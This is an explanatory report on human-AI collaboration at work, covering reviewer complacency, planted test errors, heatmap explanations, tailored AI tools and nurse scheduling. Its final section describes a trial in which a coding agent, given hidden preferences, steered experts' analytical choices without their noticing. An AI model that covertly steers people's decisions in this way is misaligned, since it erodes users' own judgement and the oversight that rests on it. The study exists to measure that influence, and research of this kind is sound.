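Reviewers may also miss mistakes because they have stopped looking for them. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform, as a start-up with no HR department might, and had each review 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to pick applicants with good mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua could check their choices because the applications came from an international survey that had tested each person's maths.

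The recruiters received either no advice or advice from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time. They knew which AI they had, practised with feedback on the first 12 applications and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. None saw an explanation. The figures below come from the regression results for the other 32 applications.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
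|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they made better decisions is weaker. Their lead of one percentage point in correct decisions means little, and their lead in confidence-weighted accuracy is only borderline statistically significant. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but only the difference in time fits that description.

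As a rough estimate from these figures, recruiters with the 85% AI overrode about 26 recommendations for every 100 applications, and about 8 of those overrides were productive. With the 75% AI, they overrode about 47, of which about 24 were productive. That would mean they caught nearly all of the weaker AI's 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. The estimates may be off by a few points, but it is plausible that recruiters with the weaker AI checked more and made more of both productive and unproductive overrides.

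Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same data. The AI was right 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time, so the firm would have done better without the recruiters. He also notes that the instructions described one tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the other as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy figures did, and he doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

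His argument is strong for a narrow prediction like this one. Most employers want more than mathematical ability, though, and a founder who interviews applicants learns things that the software can't access. An employer may also need a reviewer for legal reasons, and would then have to keep that person alert.

Michael Lingzhi Li of Harvard Business School proposes keeping reviewers attentive by planting a small number of realistic errors in the output of a good AI, rather than deliberately buying a worse one. He described this project, which he calls "controlled error injection", to the HBS AI Institute but has not yet reported results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends planting errors, but to test whether reviewers still catch them.

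In recruitment, a firm should put its planted errors in invented applications, so that nobody loses a job because of a test. A co-founder could write five strong CVs and mark them "unsuitable". With only five CVs, a reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would still miss two or more about a quarter of the time, so one bad result should not cause alarm. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A reviewer who notices that the AI overlooked a degree may still miss that it undervalues people who have changed careers.

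Reviewers can judge some applications without AI, which keeps them in practice and gives the firm decisions to compare with the AI-assisted ones. The firm should also make it easy to correct the AI. In a 2026 experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when they had to type in the right value as well as flag the mistake. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, so a start-up might benefit from giving the reviewing to the member most sceptical of AI.

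### Hiring people and buying machines

Some research is more favourable to explanations. *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* (Gubini and Marsula, FM magazine, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants played a manager choosing either one of three job candidates or one of three machines. Both choices rested on five comparable criteria, such as annual cost and flexibility. Participants could ask an algorithm for advice at a small cost.

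Without an explanation, about 20% of participants asked for advice about the candidates, while about 50% asked for advice about the machines. An explanation raised requests for advice about candidates to nearly the level for machines, but did not reduce aversion in decisions about machines. Gubini and Marsula think that people see hiring as an emotional decision, one they doubt an algorithm can handle.

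The stakes may also matter, since choosing the wrong colleague may seem worse than choosing the wrong machine. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people became less willing to use an algorithm when more depended on the decision, even though the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert.

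These results are compatible with the CV experiments, which measured something different. Gubini and Marsula counted how often people asked for advice, and their article does not report whether explanations led to better choices. In the CV experiments, participants saw the advice without asking for it, and the researchers tested whether they could tell good advice from bad. HR employees in those experiments showed no aversion to advice labelled as coming from an AI. People may be reluctant to ask an algorithm about a job candidate but still follow its advice once they see it.

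The explanations also differed. Gubini and Marsula's explanation gave five reasons why the company's management thought the algorithm worth consulting, which made it closer to an endorsement than to an account of why the algorithm preferred one candidate. A more technical explanation also increased requests, but by less. Neither explanation would help a manager notice that the algorithm had misread a CV.

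Whether more requests for advice lead to better hiring depends on the algorithm's accuracy. Suppose managers choose the best candidate 50% of the time on their own, and everyone who asks for advice follows it. If an explanation raises the share of managers who ask from 20% to 50% and the algorithm is right 80% of the time, the share who choose the best candidate rises from 56% to 65%. If the algorithm is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation lowers that share from 48% to 45%.

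A start-up should find out how good a recruitment tool is before encouraging anyone to use it. It could take 20 applications for a job it has already filled, have two people check them against the written requirements, and compare their results with the tool's. Past hires are a poor test because a small firm makes so few.

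## Inspecting products and monitoring pumps

Colouring areas on photographs of circuit boards helped factory workers find defects, although colouring words on CVs did not help students judge job applicants. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best evidence so far that an explanation can improve decisions at work. The evidence comes from a large company, Siemens, at its plant in Zug, Switzerland.

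### A score and a heatmap

In the summer of 2021, 48 Siemens employees inspected 200 printed circuit boards from photographs on a computer, approving or rejecting each one. They had nearly 14 years' experience on average. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, for example because a component was missing or faced the wrong way. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. Twenty-six workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured suspicious areas yellow and the rest blue.

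In 2024 the researchers ran a parallel experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion. All the radiologists saw an AI's score, and about half also saw a heatmap.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
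| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that the worker rejects. It prevents workers from scoring well by approving every board. Someone who approved all 200 would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

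These figures imply that the average worker who saw only a score rejected about 8 of the 172 faultless boards and approved about 5 of the 28 defective ones. With the heatmap, the average worker wrongly rejected about 1 and wrongly approved about 2. The AI alone would have wrongly rejected 3 and wrongly approved 2. Workers without the heatmap therefore did worse than the AI, while those with it did slightly better, which is rare in research on explanations. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

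Most of the improvement came from fewer bad overrides. The average worker with only a score overrode about 17 predictions, and about 4 of those predictions were wrong. With the heatmap, the average worker overrode about 8, and about 5 of those were wrong. The share of productive overrides rose from about 25% to 64%, which suggests that workers had not stopped thinking even though they overrode half as many predictions.

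There is less evidence that the heatmap helped workers catch the AI's mistakes. In the supplement to their preprint, Senoner and colleagues show that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. Workers with only a score failed to correct it in 15 of 110 cases, compared with 4 of 130 for those with the heatmap. The difference is statistically significant, but most workers could spot these five mistakes without a heatmap, and the result might be different for subtler mistakes.

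The heatmap helped radiologists mainly by reducing their false alarms. Both groups found more lesions than the AI, which found five of the seven, but they also saw lesions that weren't there. The heatmap cut these false alarms from about 14 to about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays. It didn't appear to help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, and those who had it overrode slightly fewer wrong predictions. That comparison rests on only five images, so the difference could be due to chance.

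Later medical research is similarly mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that people did better with AI than without it in 76 of 87 studies, but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used a transparent AI to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Some accepted its false alarms, and the specialists typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual awakenings.

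Defects were also more common in the Siemens experiment than in normal production. If only 1% of boards were defective and the AI were as accurate as before, it would correctly flag about 9 boards in 1,000 and wrongly flag about 17. Roughly two in three alarms would be false, compared with 3 out of 29 in the experiment, and workers might dismiss alarms without looking closely. A heatmap could then be even more useful, because it makes a false alarm quicker to rule out, but the experiment didn't test this.

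### Reasons that people can check

A worker who sees a score of 60 knows only that something may be wrong somewhere on the board, and may decide that the AI is mistaken if they can't find the fault in five seconds. The heatmap narrows the search to one spot, and the picture of a faultless board shows what should be there. The worker can then see that a connector is missing, for example, without knowing how the AI calculated the score.

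*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, but a list of the factors behind a prediction usually doesn't. For example, a loan officer who knows that late payments added 14 points to an applicant's risk still can't tell whether that applicant will repay.

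Fok and Weld tested their idea against 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the answer, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations people could check, and they already knew the results.

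Many heatmaps also fail by this standard. If an AI identifies a bird as a sparrow and highlights its beak, the highlight shows where the AI found its evidence but not whether the bird is a sparrow. The Siemens software compared each photograph with photographs of faultless boards and coloured the places that differed, so the highlighted spot was often the defect itself. The radiologists' heatmap instead coloured the areas that had most influenced the AI, and the radiologists had no picture of the same chest without a lesion to compare it with. This may be why the heatmap helped them less.

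Even with a good heatmap, a defect is easier to confirm than the absence of one. A worker can confirm a defect by looking at one yellow spot, but has to inspect the whole of an all-blue board to confirm that it is faultless. A firm should therefore not let its inspectors look only at the yellow areas.

Written reasons are often harder to check than a picture, and at MIT Solve people seem to have relied on them instead of checking. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a language model's answers to maths problems were right. The students were correct 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The study was small, so the reasoning may not have done any harm, but it didn't help much.

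A better model may not solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues also used other language models as judges, and found that more accurate models tended to give reasons that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding outside information, such as the results of a fact check, helped, but rewriting the reasons in a different style didn't.

Links to sources can make written reasons easier to check. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a fact-checking study in which people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

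### Explaining a pump alarm takes several people

A circuit-board inspector can often check an alarm alone, because the evidence is on the screen and the inspector knows what the board should look like. When an alarm comes from machine sensors, there may be no single person who knows enough to check it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes how a pump manufacturer handles this problem. The chapter draws on interviews and group discussions at two industrial companies, neither of them a start-up.

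The manufacturer's customer service team uses sensors to monitor pumps at customers' sites. Its software gives two kinds of warning. One follows fixed rules and appears when a reading passes a known limit. The other comes from a machine-learning model that looks for unusual patterns in the data (outliers). The model can detect problems that nobody has written a rule for, but an outlier may be harmless.

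When the model reports an outlier, data analysts help the service technicians see which combination of readings caused it. The technicians, sometimes with the engineers who develop the pumps, then judge whether the outlier indicates a fault or a rare but normal event.

Suppose the model flags a pump at a dairy at three in the morning. An analyst finds that the motor was drawing more current than usual while the flow stayed normal. A technician knows that a worn bearing could cause this, but also that the dairy pumps cream, which is thicker than milk, at that hour. An engineer can work out whether cream alone would explain the extra current. The analyst's explanation is accurate, but it becomes useful only when the others add what they know about pumps and dairies.

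Once the team understands an outlier, it can add a rule to the older software. In the dairy example, the rule might be to warn when the current is high and the flow is normal, unless the pump is moving cream. A technician who gets this warning can then read the rule that triggered it. The company still needs the black box to discover new problems, but it can watch for known ones with an interpretable model.

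Herrmann argues that managers have to provide time for this work during normal working hours. They also have to say when staff may stop to look for an explanation and for how long. Employees need to know that their colleagues and bosses will welcome a challenge to the AI. Otherwise a technician with six more customers to visit has good reason to accept the alarm, or ignore it, without asking anyone. Someone also has to explain the result to the customer, who may have to stop production for a repair.

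In the other case, a German car manufacturer's chassis division, with about 1,500 staff, was introducing software to predict machine breakdowns. Early tests produced many false alarms. An operator had to inspect the machine after each one, so operators began collecting warnings and dealing with the most urgent first.

The staff disagreed about who should be allowed to adjust the system. Managers considered limiting this to a few "key users", partly because they feared that operators would change the settings to give themselves less maintenance work. Operators objected that the key users would know too little about individual machines. Herrmann describes an alternative in which operators try out a change and a team checks it against past cases before making it permanent.

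Herrmann acknowledges that research has not yet substantiated these ways of organising the work. The chapter doesn't measure whether the pump team catches more faults than a technician working alone, or whether the extra meetings bring enough benefit to justify holding them. It provides better evidence of what people need in order to understand an alarm than of how useful that understanding is.

### A firm with no data analyst

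Neither the Siemens experiment nor Herrmann's cases show how a small firm manages without a data analyst, so the suggestions below are inferences.

The firm could keep the technician's role and have its vendor cover part of the analyst's. Before buying, it should ask whether each alarm will name the readings that caused it and plot them against their normal range. A brewer who sees that a pump's temperature has risen for three days can act on it, whereas "anomaly score 0.87" is little help. For alarms that nobody can explain, the firm could pay for an occasional hour with the vendor's analyst.

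It could also keep discussing alarms and writing down their causes. If a brewery gets three alarms a week and two people spend 15 minutes on each, this takes an hour and a half of working time a week. After a few months, the notes would show which alarms were usually false and which could become simple rules. The brewery should also record breakdowns that came without a warning, because a list of alarms doesn't include what the system missed.

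A language model could help staff read an unfamiliar chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven kinds of explanation chart, with and without text from a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The gain was largest, at 0.53 points, for a circuit-board heatmap of the kind the Siemens workers used.

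But the experiment measured only how well people thought they understood the charts and how much they trusted the predictions, not whether they made better decisions. The text beside the circuit board also said that heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy, and that claim alone might raise trust. A firm could use such text to teach staff what the colours mean, but should still have someone look at the board or the pump.

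Visual inspection is probably the easier of the two tasks for a small firm to copy. The Siemens software learned from 50 photographs of faultless boards per product type and needed no examples of defects, which a young firm may not have. The method works best for nearly identical products. A pottery firm's handmade cups differ in shape and glaze, so the heatmap might colour harmless variations yellow. The firm could test this in an afternoon by running 50 good cups through the system and counting the false alarms, then adding a few cracked cups to see whether it marks the cracks.

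## Advising sales staff and planning shifts

In most experiments on explanations, everyone in a group sees the same screen. But people work differently, and a chart that helps one person may distract another. A firm might get more out of an AI tool by fitting it to its users. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea on sales staff at a multinational pharmaceutical company.

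### One tool, introduced in two ways

The salespeople's job included booking meetings with doctors and other decision-makers. *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, a summary from Krakowski's own university, the Stockholm School of Economics, describes three groups. One worked as usual, one received a standard AI tool, and one received the same tool fitted to each person's preferred way of working. The journal issue that published the study closed for submissions in December 2022, so the tool probably predates today's chatbots.

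For the fitting, the researchers varied work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives, which have little to do with the screen. Authority is the most closely related to the interface because it determines whether a salesperson may override a recommendation.

The researchers divided the staff into adaptors, who like to improve established methods, and innovators, who like to try different ones. The labels come from the psychologist Michael Kirton. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* cites his 1976 measure and later studies of its validity and stability, so the researchers probably used that questionnaire or a similar one. Kirton's questionnaire has 32 items and gives a score from 32 to 160, with adaptors at the low end. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so two people who score 95 and 97 may be placed in different groups although they work in much the same way.

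Suppose the AI suggests which doctors sales staff should visit this week. A firm might give an adaptor a fixed order of visits, step-by-step training and a bonus for completing the list. It might give an innovator the same list with permission to rearrange it, and a bonus for winning new customers.

| | Meetings booked | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored introduction | +40% | +16% |
| Standard introduction | −20% | −20% |

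These changes appear to be relative to the group that worked as usual, without AI. If that group sold 100 units, the tailored group sold 116 and the standard group 80, so the tailored group sold 45% more than the standard group but only 16% more than the group without AI.

Meetings rose faster than sales, so the tailored group sold about 17% less per meeting than the group without AI. The extra meetings may have been with less promising customers. Sales may also lag behind meetings, which would fit the school's statement that the sales increase grew over time.

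### Did the match cause the gain?

Both groups had the same AI tool, so the tool itself can't explain the difference in sales. But the tailored group had different training, authority and incentives, and a better bonus scheme could raise anyone's sales. Comparing tailored, standard and no AI therefore can't show whether the tailored packages worked because they matched each type of salesperson or because they were better than the standard introduction for everyone. To test this, an experiment would have to give some adaptors the package designed for innovators, and some innovators the package designed for adaptors. If the match matters, each type should sell more with its own package. If both packages are simply better than the standard introduction, adaptors should do about as well with either.

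Krakowski and colleagues attribute the loss in the standard group to role conflicts and ambiguities, based on qualitative evidence. For example, a salesperson might not know whether to follow the AI's list or the plan agreed with a manager. The University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* also mentions disrupted workflows, and the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* adds lack of use as another explanation.

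Lack of use can't fully explain why these staff sold 20% less than staff without the AI, since ignoring a tool should leave sales about the same as not having it. They must have lost something, such as time or a working routine. This loss accounts for 20 of the 36 percentage points between the two AI groups. A firm might avoid much of it, without measuring anyone's cognitive style, by making clear when staff should use the AI and who makes the final decision.

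The researchers also analysed login records. Tailoring changed how people used the system, and the University of Geneva reports that they used it more, which partly explains the higher sales. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main comparison, because the experiment varied how the company introduced the tool but not how often each person logged in, and people whose sales are going well may open it more.

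Later studies have tailored the AI itself. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), people with a personalised assistant produced better marketing campaigns and found the AI more useful. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* describes research on advertising in which extraverted people did better work with an extraverted AI.

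A recommendation in a style the user likes may also be more persuasive when it is wrong. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) has a good design for testing this. An AI argues for a ranking of three companies and presents it as its own judgement, but the researchers set the ranking by rotating through all six possible orders, so it carries no information about the companies. If people move further towards the ranking when the AI adapts its tone to their personality, the adaptation has made the AI more persuasive without giving them better information. A firm could run a small version of this test before it buys an assistant that adapts to its staff.

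### A shift plan with forecasts and reasons

Users can also help design a tool before it is introduced. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, developed a prototype with the help of an experienced shift planner and tested it with 16 staff at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their deputies, who plan shifts, and four were nurses. A restaurant owner who writes a weekly rota has a similar problem with fewer rules.

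The software forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent over the next 30 days. It counts 480 minutes of care per nurse per shift, so a forecast of 2,400 minutes calls for five nurses. The forecast appears below the shift plan as a dark line. In two of the three versions tested, a lighter band around the line shows the 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true figure 19 times out of 20. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit their test questions, so the bands don't show how uncertain a real model would be.

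A separate screen suggests changes to the plan, using a program that follows fixed rules. The program adds up penalties for having too many or too few nurses and for breaking scheduling rules, such as the limit of five working days in a row. It then looks for single changes that lower the total. If six nurses are on a shift that needs five, it may suggest a day off for one of them, with the reason "reduction of overstaffing". The reason names the penalty that the change reduces most, so it describes what the program did. A planner can check it by counting the names on the shift, but it doesn't explain why this nurse should have the day off rather than one of the other five.

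### Bands that people misread

Participants were very good at finding the days when the plan needed changing, with or without the bands, but much worse at reading the bands. On a scale from 0 (naming none of the right days) to 1 (naming exactly the right days), they averaged 0.38 for the days with the least uncertainty about care demand and 0.31 for those with the most uncertainty about absences.

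The usual mistake was to judge uncertainty by the height of the band instead of its width. If the band runs from seven to eight nurses on Tuesday and from three to six on Wednesday, Wednesday is more uncertain, but someone who looks for the peak will pick Tuesday. The mistake persisted even though a note behind an information button explained that width was what mattered.

The bands also made people less confident. Average confidence was 5.0 out of 7 without them and 3.9 with them. It was 4.4 in a third version, which added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened. Only the drop from 5.0 to 3.9 was statistically significant. Seeing a track record has helped managers order stock, but its benefit here is unclear, and everyone saw this version last, after the most practice.

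Lower confidence would be welcome on days when the forecast is unreliable. The researchers asked about confidence only once per version, so they can't tell from their data whether it fell on those days. Since most participants misread the bands, the drop probably came more from confusion than from good judgement.

Even those who understood the bands wondered what they were for. "What do I do with the uncertainty?" asked one. Another suggested planning spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend building such advice into the display and replacing the bands with colours or short warnings. They also cite an experiment on skin cancer screening in which people adjusted their reliance on the AI better when its uncertainty was shown as a frequency. A café's rota could combine these ideas: "On 19 out of 20 days like this one, you will need between three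 and six people. Schedule four and keep two on call." Nobody has tested that wording, but it does give the owner a specific staffing plan.

### Where the planners looked

To find out how people used the reasons, the researchers had participants wear glasses that recorded where they looked and for how long. They divided the screen into the list of suggestions, the list of broken rules and the shift plan. Each participant worked through six suggestions with reasons and six without, in an order that varied between people.

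| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time on suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of looking time on shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Seconds on suggestions (average) | 28 | 42 |
| Seconds on shift plan (average) | 124 | 104 |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Participants spent about 162 seconds on the three areas in both versions, so the time they spent on the reasons mostly reduced the time they spent on the plan. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reassured planners and replaced checking, as narratives may have done at MIT Solve.

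A more favourable reading is that a planner who sees the word "overstaffing" knows what to count, and so may need less time to check the plan properly. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers recorded how many suggestions people accepted but not whether they were right to accept them. Making two of the six suggestions deliberately bad would have helped. If planners who were given reasons had accepted more of these, that would have shown that the reassuring effect was harmful.

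Eleven of the 16 interviewees called the reasons meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. Three complained about too much text, and three had not noticed the reasons at all. But people accepted almost the same number of suggestions with or without the reasons, and their confidence barely changed.

The reasons may still have affected acceptance, because with 16 people the average difference of 0.06 suggestions has a wide margin of error. The paper doesn't report the correlation between each person's two results, but if it was 0.5, the margin is about 0.87 suggestions, or nearly 15 percentage points. The nurse study could easily have missed an effect, in either direction, as large as the 12 points that narratives added at MIT Solve. Assuming the same correlation, a study would need about 40 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect, and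 about 230 for a 5-point effect.

The change in where people looked is statistically significant even in this small sample, but all the participants came from one hospital and worked with partly invented data. They were also thinking aloud, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Results from real use are more encouraging, but their cause is less certain. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Shia and colleagues, who introduced a scheduling system with SHAP explanations for 156 nurses. Scheduling took much less time and produced fewer errors. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were also more satisfied. But the study compared results before and after the system was introduced, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Satisfied nurses may also have been more willing to read the explanations.

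### What tailoring costs

The pharmaceutical experiment measured meetings and sales at work, the outcomes a firm cares about, but it changed four things at once. The nurse study's test of reasons changed only a line of text under each suggestion, so the cause is clear, but it measured attention, acceptance and opinion on a prototype. The pharmaceutical experiment is therefore more useful to a founder deciding whether tailoring is worthwhile, and the nurse study to one deciding how much text to put on a screen.

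The pharmaceutical company's way of tailoring takes management time because someone has to assess each employee, prepare two kinds of training and run two sets of procedures. Staff may also object if colleagues in the same job earn their bonuses in different ways.

Mistakes in matching could be expensive. Suppose a well-matched salesperson sells 16% more and a badly matched one sells 20% less, as the standard group did. A firm that matches three people in four correctly then gains 7% on average (0.75 × 16 − 0.25 × 20), while one that matches people by tossing a coin loses 2%. A bad match could cost the firm more or less than this, because the 20% loss came from a standard introduction and not from giving people the wrong package.

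A small firm would also struggle to tell whether tailoring had worked. Suppose it has four salespeople, tailors the tool for two of them, and each person's monthly sales typically vary by 30% around the average. After a year, the difference in sales between the pairs would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, more than the gain the firm hopes to find.

An owner may find it easier to tailor AI support to experience than to cognitive style, because the owner already knows who is new. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at a meal delivery platform in which AI suggestions helped less experienced customer service agents most. In the nurse study, one participant thought the reasons would be especially useful to less experienced planners, and another said the same of the uncertainty display. Time in the job is a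 safer guide to experience than people's ratings of their own AI knowledge, which can mislead.

A firm that buys a standard product can still change its procedures, authority, training and incentives without the vendor's permission, because these lie outside the software. It could let one salesperson work through the AI's list in order and another choose from it. It could also write down who decides when the list conflicts with a customer's wishes. If it has only a handful of staff, it can skip the questionnaire and ask each person which arrangement they prefer, then let them switch after a month.

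The screen itself is harder to change. Some products let users hide a chart or show reasons only on request, which would suit the planner who preferred the version without reasons because "less is more". If the product has no such settings, the owner can copy the forecast into a shared rota and add what it lacks, such as "keep a spare person free on Friday". Several of the nurses also wanted the software to consider colleagues' wishes. In a firm of six, whoever writes the rota probably knows these already and can add them by hand.

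## Analysing data with an AI agent

The nurses' scheduling software suggested one change at a time, and the planner accepted or rejected each. An AI agent carries out the whole analysis. A founder who sells coffee by subscription might give it two years of orders and ask whether free samples bring in customers who stay. The agent defines what counts as staying, drops incomplete records, picks a statistical method, runs the code and recommends whether to keep offering the samples. The founder can reject the recommendation, but the interface may never prompt her to approve the definition of "staying", even though a different definition could reverse the recommendation.

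Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a classifier to work out who made each decision in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In data analysis, these two kinds of decision are hard to separate. For example, choosing whether to count a customer who pauses for a month as lost is a detail of the analysis and also a judgement about the business.

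Using an AI agent also changes where explanations come from. A SHAP chart comes from a method separate from the model it explains, but when the founder asks an agent "why?", the agent writes its own explanation. That explanation may be accurate and still leave out reasons to choose a different option.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who use an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or product.

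The participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either offering it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions that the researchers built into the task.

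| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to average | Each farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

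For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly favoured the other option. Participants didn't know about the coin flips. KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), adds that none of them guessed.

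On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because a coin flip determined which option the agent preferred, 50% of choices would have matched by chance, even if 80% of participants would always have chosen yield per hectare. The agent's preference raised the chance of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. If that preference either determined a decision or had no effect on it, it determined 72% of decisions, and half of the other 28% matched by chance.

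On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and on 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick reports that even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points (p = .069), but the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 35 points. However, the four earlier preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore steer the conclusion without arguing for it. The prediction analysis was exploratory, and the four preferences, each set by a coin flip, have 16 possible combinations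 for only 50 people, so some of the gain in accuracy may be luck.

Most participants were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 people had begun. These limitations make the exact figures less certain, but they cannot fully account for an effect as large as 72 points.

### Reasons that leave out the agent

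When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The answers can't establish whether the agent influenced people without their noticing. Someone who writes "I used yield per hectare because the cost records are patchy" has given a proper reason, whoever thought of it first. People asked to defend a method usually describe its merits rather than the conversation that led to it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

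But older research makes the less flattering reading plausible. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they did students. The students admitted it, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

If the founder of a small firm asks an analyst to explain a choice, a good answer doesn't show that the analyst considered the alternative, because the analyst may be repeating the AI agent's explanation.

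### When neither option is wrong

The measures of reliance used so far need a right answer, and in this trial the agent's recommendations on method were not wrong.

Suppose the cooperative has ten farms. Nine small ones gain 5% from the advice, and one large farm, which grows half of the total crop, gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5% if each farm counts equally, which is enough to expand the service, but 2.5% if farms are weighted by production, which is not enough. Both calculations are correct, and later harvests cannot show which one to use, because that depends on whether the cooperative exists to help its members or to grow more food.

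Following the agent can be sensible in such cases. An analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses little by using the one the agent suggests, and the agent can help in other ways. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips decided only what the agent favoured, not who used it, so these differences may partly reflect which analysts worked without AI. Even so, a founder who avoids agents for fear of their influence might end up with a worse analysis.

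The agent may make a decision that the firm should make itself. In the coffee example, counting every customer equally suits a company that wants a large following, while counting revenue suits one that needs cash by March. The founder knows which she needs, but the agent has that information only if she has provided it.

Another problem arises when many firms use the same agent. When assigned no preference, the agent in the trial chose the same five options in 91% of runs, whereas coin flips would produce any given set about 3% of the time. If five consultants use it and all recommend ending the service, their client may think five people have confirmed the result. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus.

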